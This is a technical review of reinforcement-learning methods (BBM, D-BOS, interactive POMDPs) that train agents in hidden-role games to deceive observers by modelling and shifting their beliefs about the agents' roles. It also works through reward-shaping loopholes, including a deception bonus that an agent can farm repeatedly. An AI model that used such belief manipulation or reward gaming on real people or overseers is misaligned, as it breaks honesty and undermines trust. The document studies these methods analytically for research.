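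Observers can also miss the action. A blue soldier who was elsewhere when a shot was fired may find the body later and still learn something about who fired. Aitchison and colleagues acknowledge that their model does not handle such delayed evidence.

Thought-tracing deals with the problem by having the language model estimate what a character could perceive at each point in the text before it judges any action. If David opens a cabinet and finds it empty, the method infers that he thought the object might be there and now knows that it isn't. Kim and colleagues tested this on conversations that people join and leave, so that some participants miss what the others say. GPT-4o alone answered every question about a conversation correctly in 11% of cases. It reached 42% with thought-tracing, 41% when told to reason step by step, and 55% with both. The questions test whether the model can track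 who knows what, but nobody in the conversations is rewarded for misleading it.

### Opponents that keep learning

During co-training, a policy can change faster than an observer learns it. Suppose an observer has correctly learned that red soldiers approach with probability 0.6 and blue soldiers with probability 0.3. Red soldiers then learn to approach only 20% of the time. The observer still treats approaching as a sign of red and wandering as a sign of blue, so its average belief that a red soldier is red falls to 0.167. Its average belief that a blue soldier is red is 0.188, so it now suspects blue soldiers slightly more than red ones.

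Once the observer learns red's new policy, wandering becomes the suspicious action, raising the probability of red from 0.2 to 0.222, while an approach lowers it to 0.143. Red now benefits from approaching more often, and as it does, the observer's knowledge starts to go out of date again. This cycle need not end, and an observer that averages over all past games will always be partly describing policies that red no longer uses. In Rescue the General, blue's role predictions against deceptive red soldiers were on average slightly worse than head counts alone would give, though within the margin of error. A Bayesian observer with up-to-date knowledge of the policies should not expect to do worse than the head counts.

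Changing opponents also make progress hard to measure, since two sides that improve at the same rate may keep getting the same scores. Aitchison and colleagues did eight training runs, four with the deception bonus and four without. After every ten million interactions, they tested each run in 128 games, 16 against opponents from each of the eight runs. During training, one team sometimes became so dominant that the other stopped learning, so the researchers removed a player from a randomly chosen team before half the games.

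Testing an agent against other runs shows whether it can beat more than its own training partners. But all eight runs used the same algorithm and the same kind of network, so the test cannot show how the agent would do against people or differently designed programs. D-BOS, a newer method from *Differentiable Belief-based Opponent Shaping* (Sane, Sivachandran and Paleja, 2026), has the same limitation. It trains an actor to move observers' beliefs in whichever direction helps the actor win. Sane and colleagues write that they measured win rates against opponents trained alongside the actor, and that nobody yet knows whether its strategies work against unfamiliar ones. Training an observer on a varied population may help, as it did for ToMnet, but only against opponents that resemble someone in the population.

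Roles can also change between games. In a 30-step coin-collecting game that Sane and colleagues used as a test, the red player is randomly assigned an altruistic or a selfish role at the start. Even an observer who has learned both policies must infer the role anew in each game, from only 30 moves. Sane and colleagues attribute their method's small gains in this game to the short-lived roles and the lack of any signal other than movement. Rescue the General also assigns new teams every game, but its players have far more time to reveal which team they are on.

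### Beliefs that reach zero

Bayes' rule updates a role's probability by multiplying it, so a role with probability zero stays at zero whatever happens next. This is correct when the zero comes from the rules. In Avalon, only evil players can cast a fail vote, so no later display of loyalty should clear a player who has certainly cast one. It is dangerous when the zero comes from an estimated policy, because the estimate may be wrong. If an observer believes that a red soldier who has found the general would never walk away from him, and one does so as a bluff, the observer will rule out red and keep ruling it out even if the soldier then turns round and takes aim.

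Very small probabilities cause a milder version of the same problem. A red soldier that has wandered ten times looks almost certainly innocent, but the observer's confidence isn't justified if the policies used in the calculation are slightly wrong or out of date.

One remedy is a belief floor. After each update, the observer mixes its belief with an even spread over the roles:

new belief in z = (1 − α) × posterior for z + α / |Z|

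where |Z| is the number of roles and α is a small number. With two roles and α = 0.05, no probability can fall below 0.025 or rise above 0.975. The belief about the wandering soldier now levels off near 0.06, and two approaches, instead of about eight, are enough to bring it back above 0.2.

An observer would use the same formula if it thought the role had a 5% chance of being redrawn at every step. That assumption is false in a game with fixed roles, and it makes recent actions count for more than old ones and the belief drift even when there is no evidence. If red and blue pool completely, a belief of 0.2 in red rises to 0.32 after ten actions and eventually to 0.5. Mixing with the prior instead of an even spread would stop this drift. Any floor also brings back roles that the rules have excluded, unless the observer removes them again.

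Another remedy is a likelihood temperature, which weakens the evidence from every action. The observer divides the logarithm of each action probability by a number τ greater than 1. With τ = 2, evidence that would have doubled the odds multiplies them by 1.41. If someone who had certainly seen the general shot at him, the probability of red would rise from 0.2 to 0.70 instead of 0.96. Beliefs take longer to become extreme, but an action that has probability zero for some role still excludes that role, because the logarithm of zero remains negative infinity after division by τ.

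Sane and colleagues use both devices in some of their experiments to keep training stable. Their method calculates how a change in the actor's policy would affect the observer's belief several steps later. When a belief is close to zero, a small error in it causes a large error in its logarithm, and their bound on the effect on training grows accordingly. They also ignore stretches of play that end with the observer nearly certain. All of this happens in the actor's model of the observer, so the actor may keep treating a real observer as open to persuasion long after that observer has become certain.

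Thought-tracing can lose hypotheses too, since it keeps only four. When one or two hold most of the weight, it draws four new ones from the current set in proportion to their weights, so an unlikely hypothesis may disappear. If the remaining hypotheses are too similar, the language model paraphrases them. Paraphrasing restores some variety in wording but is unlikely to turn "he is loyal" into "he is a Spy".

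### Learning from the answers

Aitchison and colleagues avoid much of the difficulty by giving their agents the answers during training. Each agent has a policy module, which chooses its actions, and a deception module, which makes predictions about the other players. The deception module learns to predict roles by comparing its guesses with the true roles, and to predict what others think of the agent by comparing its guesses with their actual predictions. If a blue soldier's network gives a red soldier a 0.3 probability of being red, training pushes the red soldier's estimate of that belief towards 0.3.

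The network must also learn to predict how an agent would act in each role. Every agent's policy module calculates action probabilities for all three roles, including the two the agent is not playing, and these serve as further training targets. A person who sees a blue soldier turn north cannot look up what that soldier would have done as a lumberjack.

After training, the researchers discard the deception module and the agents play using only their own observations, so the privileged information gives them no advantage during a game. But an agent that meets new opponents cannot keep learning about them in the same way unless someone supplies their roles, policies and beliefs. Similarly, when Sane and colleagues calculate the actor's influence on an observer in D-BOS, they do not give the actor the observer's real observations, because this would no longer test whether the actor can infer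 them. However, the network that estimates those observations is trained to match the real ones.

Some of these answers are easier to replace than others. DeepRole computes its policies from the rules and needs no labelled examples. GRAIL learned from recorded Avalon games, in which the final roles are available. Aitchison and colleagues suggest that agents could infer policies from observed actions. This would work if other information, such as roles revealed after each game, showed which policy belonged to which role. Other players' beliefs are harder to obtain, because most games never reveal them. In Avalon and Werewolf, votes and accusations provide some clues. Rescue the General has neither, so a red soldier without access to blue's predictions would have to judge what blue believes from where blue walks and whom it shoots.

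## Predicting what another agent believes about you

A red soldier cannot see what blue believes, just as it cannot see the far side of the map. The partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP) is a long-established method for choosing actions when part of the map is hidden, and the interactive POMDP extends it to hidden beliefs.

A partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP) describes one agent in a world it cannot fully see. The agent holds a probability distribution over the states of the world, updates it after each action and observation, and picks the action with the best expected result. In the standard example, the tiger game, one door hides a prize worth 10 points and the other hides a tiger. A player who opens the tiger's door loses 100 points. The player can also listen before opening a door, which loses 1 point, and hears a growl from the tiger's side 85% of the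 time.

In a two-player version of the tiger problem, the tiger moves to a random door whenever either player opens one. An ordinary POMDP can include the second player only as noise, for instance by assuming that each door has a 10% chance of opening at every step. *A Framework for Sequential Planning in Multi-Agent Settings* (Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi, 2011; first released in 2005) instead makes the second player part of the state.

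An interactive state consists of the physical state and a model of the other agent. The more detailed models, called types, describe a rational agent's beliefs, goals, possible actions and how accurately it senses. Simpler models only assign probabilities to its actions. No agent can directly observe or change another agent's model, and an agent's beliefs change only when it observes something. A red soldier who wants to pass for green therefore has to do something blue will see, either directly or through its effects.

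Let i be the agent doing the modelling and j the agent it models. After each step, i updates its belief b over physical states s and models m of the other agent:

b′(s′, m′) ∝ Σ b(s, m) × P(a<sub>j</sub> | m) × P(s′ | s, a) × P(o<sub>i</sub> | s′, a) × P(o<sub>j</sub> | s′, a) × [m becomes m′]

The sum covers every earlier state and model, and everything j might have done (a<sub>j</sub>) and observed (o<sub>j</sub>). Here a is both players' actions together. The last factor is 1 if taking action a<sub>j</sub> and observing o<sub>j</sub> would turn model m into m′, and 0 otherwise. Agent i works out what j probably did and saw, and how that would have changed j's beliefs.

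Suppose that neither player knows where the tiger is, and i knows this about j. A rational j will listen, because opening a door at even odds is too dangerous. Agent i listens too and hears a growl from the left. It didn't hear what j heard, so it has to consider four possibilities:

| Tiger | j's new probability for "left" | i's belief before counting its own growl | i's belief afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
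| Left | 0.85 | 0.425 | 0.7225 |
| Left | 0.15 | 0.075 | 0.1275 |
| Right | 0.85 | 0.075 | 0.0225 |
| Right | 0.15 | 0.425 | 0.1275 |

Agent i now assigns a probability of 0.85 to the tiger being on the left, and 0.745 to j believing the same. It is less sure of j's belief than of the tiger's location because j may have heard a misleading growl.

Such estimates make j's actions easier to predict. In another of Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi's examples, i starts a three-step game with no information about what j believes. After i listens once and hears a growl from the left and no creaking door, it predicts that j will listen next with probability 0.966. An agent that treats j as noise would still put that probability at 0.8.

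The framework also lets an agent have preferences about another agent's model, although Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi expect that preferences will usually depend only on the physical state. A deception bonus is a preference about another agent's model, since it rewards red for what blue comes to believe.

### Levels of nesting

If i's model of j includes j's beliefs about i, and those include beliefs about i's beliefs about j, the description never ends and no computer can work with it. The remedy is to stop at a fixed depth. *Monte Carlo Sampling Methods for Approximating Interactive POMDPs* (2014) gives the definition in two lines:

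IS<sub>i,0</sub> = S

IS<sub>i,l</sub> = S × M<sub>j,l−1</sub>, for l ≥ 1

At level 0, the states i considers (IS) are the physical states S. At level 1, each state in IS pairs a physical state with a level-0 model of j, and at level 2, with a level-1 model of j. The calculation starts at level 0, where each model is an ordinary POMDP, and uses the actions predicted at each level to solve the level above. If every level considers M models, an agent at level l has to solve on the order of M<sup>l</sup> POMDPs. With ten models per level and three levels, that is about a thousand POMDPs.

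Some researchers number the levels of a cognitive hierarchy from −1. *Mitigating Deception in a Cognitive Hierarchy with Off-Policy Counterfactual Anomaly Detection* (Alon, Barnby and colleagues, 2024) does this and illustrates the levels with a repeated ultimatum game. In each of 12 rounds, a sender has one unit of money and offers the receiver a share of it. If the receiver refuses, both get nothing.

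| Level | What the agent represents | Ultimatum game | Hidden-role game |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | Nothing about the other's mind | A sender who offers more after a refusal, up to a limit | A soldier who plays its role and ignores what others infer |
| 0 | The other's type, inferred from its actions | A receiver who works out what kind of sender this is | A blue soldier who infers who is red |
| 1 | What a level-0 agent believes about it | A sender who works out what the receiver has concluded | A red soldier who estimates blue's belief that it is red |

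The level-0 receiver thinks it may be facing a sender who makes offers at random, and there is no point in refusing a random sender's offer to get a better one. The level-1 sender knows this, so it opens with an offer too generous for a self-interested sender. The receiver concludes that the offers are random, and the sender then cuts them sharply.

Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi use level 0 for the agent that treats everyone else as noise, so their numbers are one higher than Alon and colleagues'. Their numbers also match the usual orders of theory of mind. The tiger player who estimates what the other player believes about the tiger is at their level 1 and uses first-order theory of mind. The red soldier who estimates what blue believes about it is at their level 2 (Alon and colleagues' level 1) and uses second-order theory of mind.

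### An estimate of an estimate

Bayesian belief manipulation (BBM) puts the red soldier at this depth. Aitchison and colleagues write the nesting as a string of subscripts, which is easiest to read from left to right:

- h<sub>i</sub> is i's own history.
- h<sub>j,i</sub> is j's estimate of what i has observed.
- h<sub>i,j,i</sub> is i's estimate of j's estimate of what i has observed.
- P<sub>i,j</sub>(z) is i's estimate of the probability that j gives to i having role z.

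All of them are needed to predict one Bayesian update. When i takes an action a, the observer j has to ask how likely each role was to take it. The answer depends on h<sub>i</sub>, which j hasn't seen, so j uses h<sub>j,i</sub>. Agent i wants to know what j will conclude, but it cannot look inside j's head to find h<sub>j,i</sub>, so it uses h<sub>i,j,i</sub>. It therefore expects j's new belief in role z to be

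π<sub>z</sub>(a | h<sub>i,j,i</sub>) × P<sub>i,j</sub>(z) / Σ<sub>y</sub> π<sub>y</sub>(a | h<sub>i,j,i</sub>) × P<sub>i,j</sub>(y)

where y runs over all the roles.

In the earlier example of the shot fired east, blue's belief that the shooter was red rose to 0.96 if blue thought the shooter had seen the general, and stayed at 0.2 if not. Suppose red has seen the general. If red wrongly assumes that blue knows this, it expects a belief of 0.96 and holds back from a shot that would have left blue's belief at 0.2. If red wrongly assumes that blue doesn't know, it expects 0.2 and fires, which raises blue's belief to 0.96. Red can't tell which case it is in from its own history, which is the same in both.

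Following the formula literally would take a lot of computation. For each of the five other soldiers, red would have to reconstruct the whole sequence of views that the soldier attributes to it, then run that sequence through the policies of all three roles. Aitchison and colleagues avoid this by using a network that learns to predict the resulting action probabilities directly, since the imagined history matters only because it determines them. For each observer, the network predicts what that soldier would expect the player to do now if the player were red, green, or blue. Sane and colleagues' version of the game has ten actions, so this takes 30 numbers per observer instead of hundreds of images.

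An older version of the algorithm predicted other agents' observations, including details with no bearing on anybody's role. The shortcut avoids those predictions but makes mistakes harder to diagnose. If red misjudges how blue will interpret a shot, the network's output doesn't show whether it was wrong about where blue was looking, what blue thinks red has seen, or how blue expects red soldiers to behave.

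### The deception module

The deception module makes these predictions. Its input is the agent's own view of the map, a small colour image at each step. Convolutional layers pick out features of the image, and a recurrent layer called an LSTM carries information from one step to the next. This memory has 1,024 units, twice as many as in the policy module. The module makes four kinds of prediction about every other player:

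| Prediction | Training target | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| The other player's role | The true role | Negative log-likelihood |
| What the other player would do in each role | The action probabilities from that player's policy module | KL divergence |
| What the other player believes about this agent's role | That player's actual role prediction | KL divergence |
| What the other player expects this agent to do in each role | That player's actual action prediction | KL divergence |

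A loss is a number that training is meant to reduce. Negative log-likelihood is small when the network gives the true role a high probability. It is 0.11 for a probability of 0.9 and 1.20 for a probability of 0.3. KL divergence measures how much two distributions differ, and is zero when they are the same.

Aitchison and colleagues call the last two rows inverse predictions. To produce their targets, the training program arranges the players' predictions in a six-by-six grid, with a row for each player predicting and a column for each player predicted. Red's column, for example, contains every player's predictions about red. Swapping the rows and columns moves these predictions into red's row, where they become the targets red has to guess.

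The target for a player's role can differ from the target for another player's belief about that role. If a blue soldier gives red an 80% chance of being green, red should predict 0.8 for that soldier's belief, even though red is certainly not green. The Sally-Anne test also requires distinguishing what is true from what someone else believes.

The two modules have separate weights, so removing the deception module after training leaves the policy intact. Without that module, a trained red soldier no longer explicitly estimates what blue believes. It acts on what its policy learned while those estimates influenced its reward. If it meets a blue soldier that draws unusual conclusions, it has no separate prediction to check or correct.

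Aitchison and colleagues report how accurately each team predicts roles but not how accurate the inverse predictions are. This gap matters because the deception bonus depends on the inverse predictions. A red soldier could collect a large estimated bonus by exploiting errors in its own module while blue's beliefs about it hardly changed. Blue predicts roles less accurately when red trains with the bonus, which suggests that the estimates are at least roughly right.

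### Two stand-ins for the observer's view

The belief-shaping method D-BOS needs the same estimate, but gets it by keeping a running belief for each observer and updating it with Bayes' rule after every action. To calculate how likely each role was to take the action, it has to feed an observation into the policies. Sane and colleagues try two candidates for this observation.

The simpler stand-in, called canonical, is the actor's own observation. The actor assumes that everyone judges its actions as if they had seen what it saw. Observers can still hold different beliefs if they start from different priors, but every action gives all of them the same evidence. In the example of the shot, red has seen the general, so red always predicts that blue will take the shot as a sign of a red soldier. This stand-in cannot represent the case in which blue doesn't know what red saw. It works better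 in Avalon, because all the players see the same proposals, votes and mission results. Even there, a Spy's observation includes its own role, so calculating what a Resistance member would have done with that observation involves a situation that never occurs in the game.

The other stand-in is a learned estimate for each observer. In Avalon, a small LSTM network takes the sequence of the actor's observations, along with the observer's role and seat, and outputs an observation for that observer. Sane and colleagues define this output as what the observer believes the actor can see, but they train the network to match what the observer itself sees. These can differ. For example, a blue soldier standing behind a red one may see only trees and still realise that the red soldier has a clear view of the general. In BBM's notation, the network learns something closer to h<sub>i,j</sub>, i's estimate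 of j's own history, than to h<sub>i,j,i</sub>. It gives each observer a separate point of view but leaves out one order of theory of mind.

In Avalon, the actor, a Spy, won more often with the learned estimate than with its own observation. Looking one step ahead, it won 56% of its games with the estimate and 36% with its own observation. Looking three steps ahead, it won 51% and 42%. Each figure is an average of three training runs, and the standard errors for the actor's own observation are 11 and 9 points, so the advantage is likely but not certain. Sane and colleagues attribute it to more accurate modelling of each observer. The higher win rates could also have a less specific cause, such as a benefit from giving observers different evidence at all.

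### How errors add up

Sane and colleagues also prove a limit on how far the actor's estimate of a belief can drift. At each step, the actor calculates the log-likelihood of its action under each role, using the stand-in. An ideal Bayesian observer calculates the same quantities using its real estimate of what the actor saw. Let ε be the largest difference between the two, over all roles and steps. If the actor's estimate equals the observer's belief at the start, then after k steps

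Σ<sub>z</sub> |estimated belief in z − actual belief in z| ≤ 2kε

The proof uses the fact that k successive Bayesian updates are equivalent to adding k log-likelihoods for each role and normalising once at the end. For any role, the actor's and observer's totals differ by at most kε, so after normalising, the distance between their beliefs is at most 2kε.

This distance ranges from 0, when the beliefs are identical, to 2, when the actor is certain that the observer believes one thing and the observer is certain of another. A limit of 2 or more is therefore always met. With two roles, half the distance is the error in the probability of red. For example, the distance is 1 if red thinks blue gives this probability as 0.2 and blue actually gives it as 0.7.

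| ε | Likelihoods wrong by a factor of up to | Limit after 1 step | After 3 steps | After 5 steps | Limit reaches 2 at step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1.01 | 0.02 | 0.06 | 0.10 | 100 |
| 0.05 | 1.05 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.50 | 20 |
| 0.1 | 1.11 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 1.00 | 10 |
| 0.2 | 1.22 | 0.40 | 1.20 | 2.00 | 5 |
| 0.69 | 2 | 1.39 | 4.16 | 6.93 | 2 |

The guarantee is useful for a short stretch of play if the actor's likelihoods are within 5%, but if they are sometimes wrong by a factor of two, it is weak for one step and absent after that. For the shot at the general, assuming the wrong point of view changes the likelihood for red from 0.05 to 0.9, a factor of 18. Then ε is 2.89 and the limit is 5.78 after a single action, so the guarantee is weakest when the actor's choice of point of view matters most.

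The actual error can be much smaller than the limit. With two roles, ε = 0.1 and ten steps, the worst case is that every error makes red look 0.1 too likely and blue 0.1 too unlikely on the log scale. The log-odds are then off by 2, which can turn a belief of 0.27 in red into an estimate of 0.73. The distance between the belief and the estimate is 0.92, less than half the limit of 2. Errors in random directions would partly cancel out, but an actor that always uses its own observation may repeat the same error for as long as the observer's view differs from its own.

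The assumption about the start is more troublesome. It is reasonable at the beginning of a game, when everyone can work out the prior, but D-BOS also looks ahead from the middle of the game, starting from its own running estimate, which already contains the errors of all earlier steps. If an actor at step 200 looks three steps ahead, its prediction can contain errors from 203 steps. Even with ε at 0.01, the limit is then 4.06. ε also leaves out any difference between an ideal Bayesian observer and the network playing blue, because it compares the actor only with the ideal observer. BBM's module avoids both problems during training, since it learns to predict blue's current belief from blue's actual answers.

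Looking further ahead lets an actor plan for beliefs that take several actions to change, but it also gives errors more time to grow. Sane and colleagues cite this growth in errors to explain why their red soldier in Rescue the General won 20.5% of games when it looked three steps ahead and only 6.6% when it looked five. In Avalon, three and five steps did about equally well, at 42% and 41%. Errors should be larger in Rescue the General, where players have only partial views, than in Avalon, where nearly everything is public. But the standard error of the 20.5% is 14 points, and we cannot tell from a win rate whether the actor lost because it misjudged what blue believed.

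## How a deception bonus turns a change of belief into reward

BBM's bonus comes straight out of Bayes' rule. Dividing the observer's new belief in the actor's true role by the old one gives the update ratio:

ρ = π<sub>true</sub>(a | h) / Σ<sub>z</sub> π<sub>z</sub>(a | h) × P(z)

The numerator is the probability that a player with the actor's true role would take action a. The denominator is the average probability of that action over all roles, weighted by the observer's belief P(z) in each. The actor has to estimate all of this, including h, which here is the actor's guess at what the observer thinks the actor has seen. The deception bonus is -log ρ, using the natural logarithm.

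In the running example, a red soldier approaches the general with probability 0.6 and a blue soldier with probability 0.3, and the prior for red is 0.2. This makes ρ 1.67 for approaching and 0.625 for wandering, so a red soldier earns -0.51 by approaching and +0.47 by wandering.

Aitchison and colleagues wanted a reward that is positive when ρ is below 1 and negative when it is above. The formula 1 - ρ would also do that. Logarithms have the advantage that they add up neatly over time, but they make the bonus depend on the proportional change in a belief, however small the belief already is:

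| Blue's belief that the soldier is red | Bonus for approaching | Bonus for wandering | Belief after wandering |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | -0.68 | +0.56 | 0.006 |
| 0.2 | -0.51 | +0.47 | 0.125 |
| 0.5 | -0.29 | +0.32 | 0.364 |
| 0.99 | -0.005 | +0.007 | 0.983 |

Aitchison and colleagues count it as an advantage that players gain little by deceiving someone who already knows their role, as in the bottom row. The top row shows a drawback, which is that a red soldier whom blue already thinks 99% innocent earns more by wandering than one under real suspicion, although blue is unlikely to treat a soldier differently at 0.006 than at 0.01. The bonus also doesn't run out, since each turn of wandering is still worth about 0.56 as the belief approaches zero. A soldier above suspicion can therefore keep earning the bonus by wandering when it should be searching for the general.

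They also point out that players have no reason to pretend when they lose nothing by not pretending. In the earlier example of the shot fired east, red loses 1.57 if blue is sure that red had seen the general. If blue is sure that red had not seen the general, the shot is equally likely from either team, so ρ is 1 and red loses nothing.

The model makes three assumptions:

1. All players who are not deceiving update their beliefs by Bayes' rule.
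2. Everyone knows the policy of each role.
3. Nobody goes beyond second-order theory of mind.

The first lets the actor predict the new belief from the old one, the second supplies the action probabilities, and the third stops the chain of estimates. The trained agents satisfy the first two only approximately. Aitchison and colleagues also note, in discussing future work, that the model allows only one deceptive team.

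### From one update to a training reward

A red soldier usually has several observers, and its bonus is the sum of one term for each. (Aitchison and colleagues write that they sum the estimates of ρ, but presumably they sum -log ρ, since that is how they define the bonus.) All observers count equally, so misleading the lumberjack earns as much as misleading a blue soldier, even though only blue can rescue the general. Dead players neither earn bonuses nor count as observers.

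Estimated updates for soldiers out of sight add a lot of noise, so the training program includes only a random 10% of these soldiers at each step. It keeps some because a soldier who misses an action may still come across its consequences, such as a body.

The program then clips the raw bonus to between -20 and 20. This hardly affects ordinary play, since one observer's belief would have to fall by a factor of about 485 million to produce a bonus of 20. Clipping mainly protects training from freak outputs of the network. Next, the program sets the bonus to zero for every team but red and rescales it so that its total over future steps has a variance of 1. It also multiplies the bonus by a warm-up factor, which rises steadily from 0 to 1 over the first 10 million of 300 million interactions. During this period the agents can learn the game without much distraction. What remains goes into the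 reward for that step:

r = r<sub>ext</sub> + α × r<sub>int</sub>

Here r<sub>ext</sub> is the extrinsic reward, r<sub>int</sub> is the processed bonus and α is its weight. Aitchison and colleagues set α to 0.5 for red because in early tests this value made deception the source of about a quarter of red's reward. They kept this share small so that red would still play to win.

Because of the rescaling, α alone does not determine how many points a given change of belief earns. If the spread of the bonus totals doubles during training, halving blue's suspicion earns half as many points as before.

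### The sum over a whole game

It follows from the formula, though Aitchison and colleagues do not work it out, that the bonuses nearly cancel when one adds them up. Let b<sub>t</sub> be an observer's belief in the actor's true role after t actions. Each update multiplies the belief by ρ, so each bonus equals log b<sub>t</sub> - log b<sub>t+1</sub>. If the belief after one action is the prior for the next, every belief between the first and the last appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, and after T actions

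total bonus = log b<sub>0</sub> - log b<sub>T</sub>

Two red soldiers who do the same things in a different order therefore end up with the same total:

| Actions | Blue's belief after each | Bonus for each | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approach, wander, wander | 0.333, 0.222, 0.140 | -0.511, +0.405, +0.460 | 0.354 |
| Wander, wander, approach | 0.125, 0.075, 0.140 | +0.470, +0.505, -0.620 | 0.354 |

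A soldier can lose at most 1.61 in this way, when blue's belief in the truth starts at 0.2 and rises to 1. Its gain has no limit, because the logarithm of a belief falls without bound as the belief approaches zero. The belief floor of 0.025 described earlier would limit its total gain to log(0.2 / 0.025) = 2.08.

This calculation ignores discounting. Reinforcement-learning agents usually count later rewards for less, and in BBM a reward is worth 0.99 times as much for each step that it lies in the future. With a discount factor γ, the total becomes

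log b<sub>0</sub> - [(1 - γ) Σ<sub>t=1…T</sub> γ<sup>t-1</sup> log b<sub>t</sub> + γ<sup>T</sup> log b<sub>T</sub>]

The expression in square brackets is a weighted average of the log-belief after every action. With γ = 0.99, the belief after the first action has a weight of 1%, each later weight is 1% smaller than the one before, and the final belief gets the remaining weight. Half the weight falls on the first 69 actions. In a 500-step game, the final belief gets only 0.7%. A red soldier that maximises this total tries to keep blue's suspicion low on average over the next hundred steps or so, not just at the end.

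### Reward shaping

Reward shaping means giving a learning agent extra rewards to guide it, and it can go wrong. *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Klassen, 2016) quotes a 1998 report about a program learning to ride a simulated bicycle. Its designers, Randløv and Alstrøm, rewarded it for riding towards a goal but did not punish it for riding away. It learned to ride in circles near the starting point, collecting the reward on every lap.

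Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a kind of extra reward that avoids the problem. The designer gives every state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, and rewards a move from s to s′ with

F = γΦ(s′) - Φ(s)

Riding towards the goal raises the potential and riding away lowers it, so a full circle earns nothing. In Klassen's proof, Q(s, a) is the total reward that an agent can expect if it takes action a in state s and plays as well as possible afterwards. Adding the shaping reward F turns this into Q(s, a) - Φ(s), which subtracts the same amount from the value of every action in a state, so the best action stays the same. Ng and colleagues also proved that any other form of shaping reward can lead to worse policies unless one knows more about the problem.

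BBM's bonus almost has this form. If the potential is -log b, where b is the observer's belief in the actor's true role, the bonus is Φ(s′) - Φ(s), with the γ missing. The state then has to include the observer's belief, as it does in an interactive POMDP. Without discounting, γ is 1 and the bonus matches the form exactly. But because games end, the theorem needs an extra condition to guarantee that the bonus doesn't change which policy is best.

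Grześ (2017), in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, shows that when play stops after N steps, the shaping rewards add γ<sup>N</sup>Φ(s<sub>N</sub>) - Φ(s<sub>0</sub>) to the agent's total. The agent cannot affect the starting state's potential, Φ(s<sub>0</sub>), but its actions help determine where it ends up and so affect Φ(s<sub>N</sub>). In Grześ's example, the task can end in two places. One is worth 100 points and has a potential of 10, and the other is worth nothing and has a potential of 1,000. An agent with the shaping reward prefers the worthless one unless γ is below about 0.1.

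For BBM, the corresponding term is the observer's final belief. Suppose red can either shoot the general in front of a blue soldier, who then becomes certain that the shooter is red, or hide until time runs out, which leaves that soldier's belief at 0.001. Red scores 10 points for the kill and 5 for the timeout. Without discounting, the bonuses add up to -1.61 for the kill and +5.30 for hiding. If each unit of bonus is worth half a point, the totals are 9.2 for the kill and 7.65 for hiding, so red should shoot. If each unit is worth a full point, the totals are 8.39 and 10.30, so red should hide. With four blue witnesses instead of one, red should hide even at half a point per unit, although being recognised after the kill can't hurt red because the general's death ends the game.

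Grześ's remedy is to set the potential to zero wherever play stops. *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* (2024) does the same for intrinsic rewards, including ones that depend on more than the current state. In BBM, this would make red lose at the end whatever it had earned by looking innocent. Without discounting, every policy would then receive the same total of log b<sub>0</sub>, or -1.61. The bonus could still help red discover useful deceptions during training, but it would not give red a reason to deceive for its own sake. *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (2025) describes another method, PIES, which gradually reduces the shaping reward to zero by the end of training. BBM's warm-up does the opposite, raising the bonus from zero to full strength and keeping it there for the last 290 million interactions. Aitchison and colleagues wanted agents with an incentive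 to mislead. The uncancelled final term provides one, which is also why they had to keep α small.

Grześ cites proofs that potential-based rewards preserve the Nash equilibria in games with several learners, even if each player has its own potential, but argues that a nonzero potential at the end of a game can create a new equilibrium. BBM adds a further difficulty because its potential depends on an observer that is also learning. Bahrpeyma (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, notes that the classical guarantee covers a fixed potential, whereas in many current systems the source of guidance changes along with the learner during training.

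### When the bonuses do not cancel

The cancellation also depends on each update starting from the belief the previous one produced. BBM's deception module does not enforce this, because it predicts the observer's current belief afresh at every step. Suppose the module always estimates blue's belief at 0.2 and always predicts that blue will take wandering as a sign of innocence. It then rewards red for lowering the belief from 0.2 to 0.125, starts again from 0.2 at the next step, and rewards red again. A hundred turns of wandering would earn red 47 while blue's belief stayed the same, much as the bicycle earned reward by circling. Training moves the module's predictions towards blue's actual beliefs, so such a large error should not last long, but the method does not force successive predictions to be consistent.

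The belief at the end of one bonus calculation should sometimes differ from the belief at the start of the next, because blue's suspicion of red also rises when another stranger proves to be blue. BBM doesn't penalize red for this rise, and red can earn a bonus by bringing the belief back down. This bonus fairly rewards red's own influence, but the bonuses no longer add up to the overall change in blue's belief.

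### Is the bonus short-sighted?

Sane and colleagues call BBM "fundamentally myopic" because it computes the bonus separately at each step. They contrast it with D-BOS, which looks several steps ahead.

The BBM agent can learn to plan ahead even though the deception bonus is calculated one step at a time, because training maximises the sum of future rewards. Agents learn to plan for a win, which is also rewarded in a single step, for the same reason. BBM's policy network has a separate output that estimates the future bonus, and training combines this with the estimate of future game reward to judge each action. A red soldier can therefore learn to take a suspicious step towards the general, despite a penalty of 0.51, if this puts it in a position to help blue and look innocent for the next twenty steps. An agent that maximised only the current bonus would never take that step. Sane and colleagues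 describe the BBM agent as greedily minimising ρ at every step, but PPO, the algorithm that trains it, optimises for future rewards as well.

D-BOS has an advantage in assigning credit because it links a change in the policy directly to a learned estimate of how much game reward the observer's later belief will bring. A BBM agent has to discover by trial and error that an action makes later deception easier, which is slow when the deception comes long after the action.

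Sane and colleagues also object that the direction of BBM's bonus is fixed in advance, which a longer horizon would not change. The bonus always rewards red for making blue less sure of the truth, whether or not that helps red win. In their tests, BBM did worse than PPO without a bonus, and they took this as evidence against myopic deception. The fixed direction or the size of the bonus seems a more likely cause than the horizon.

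### What a deceiver can expect to earn

How much bonus red should expect from its next action depends on what the observer knows. Suppose first that the observer knows red's real policy, and write π̄ for the average policy in the denominator of ρ. Red takes each action with probability π<sub>red</sub>(a), so its expected bonus is

-Σ<sub>a</sub> π<sub>red</sub>(a) × log [π<sub>red</sub>(a) / π̄(a)] = -KL(π<sub>red</sub> ‖ π̄)

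This is minus the KL divergence between the two policies. KL divergence is never negative, so the expected bonus is never positive. In the running example it is 0.6 × (-0.51) + 0.4 × 0.47 = -0.12. Red does best against such an observer by making π<sub>red</sub> equal to π̄, which makes the expected bonus zero. With only two roles, that means acting exactly like a blue soldier.

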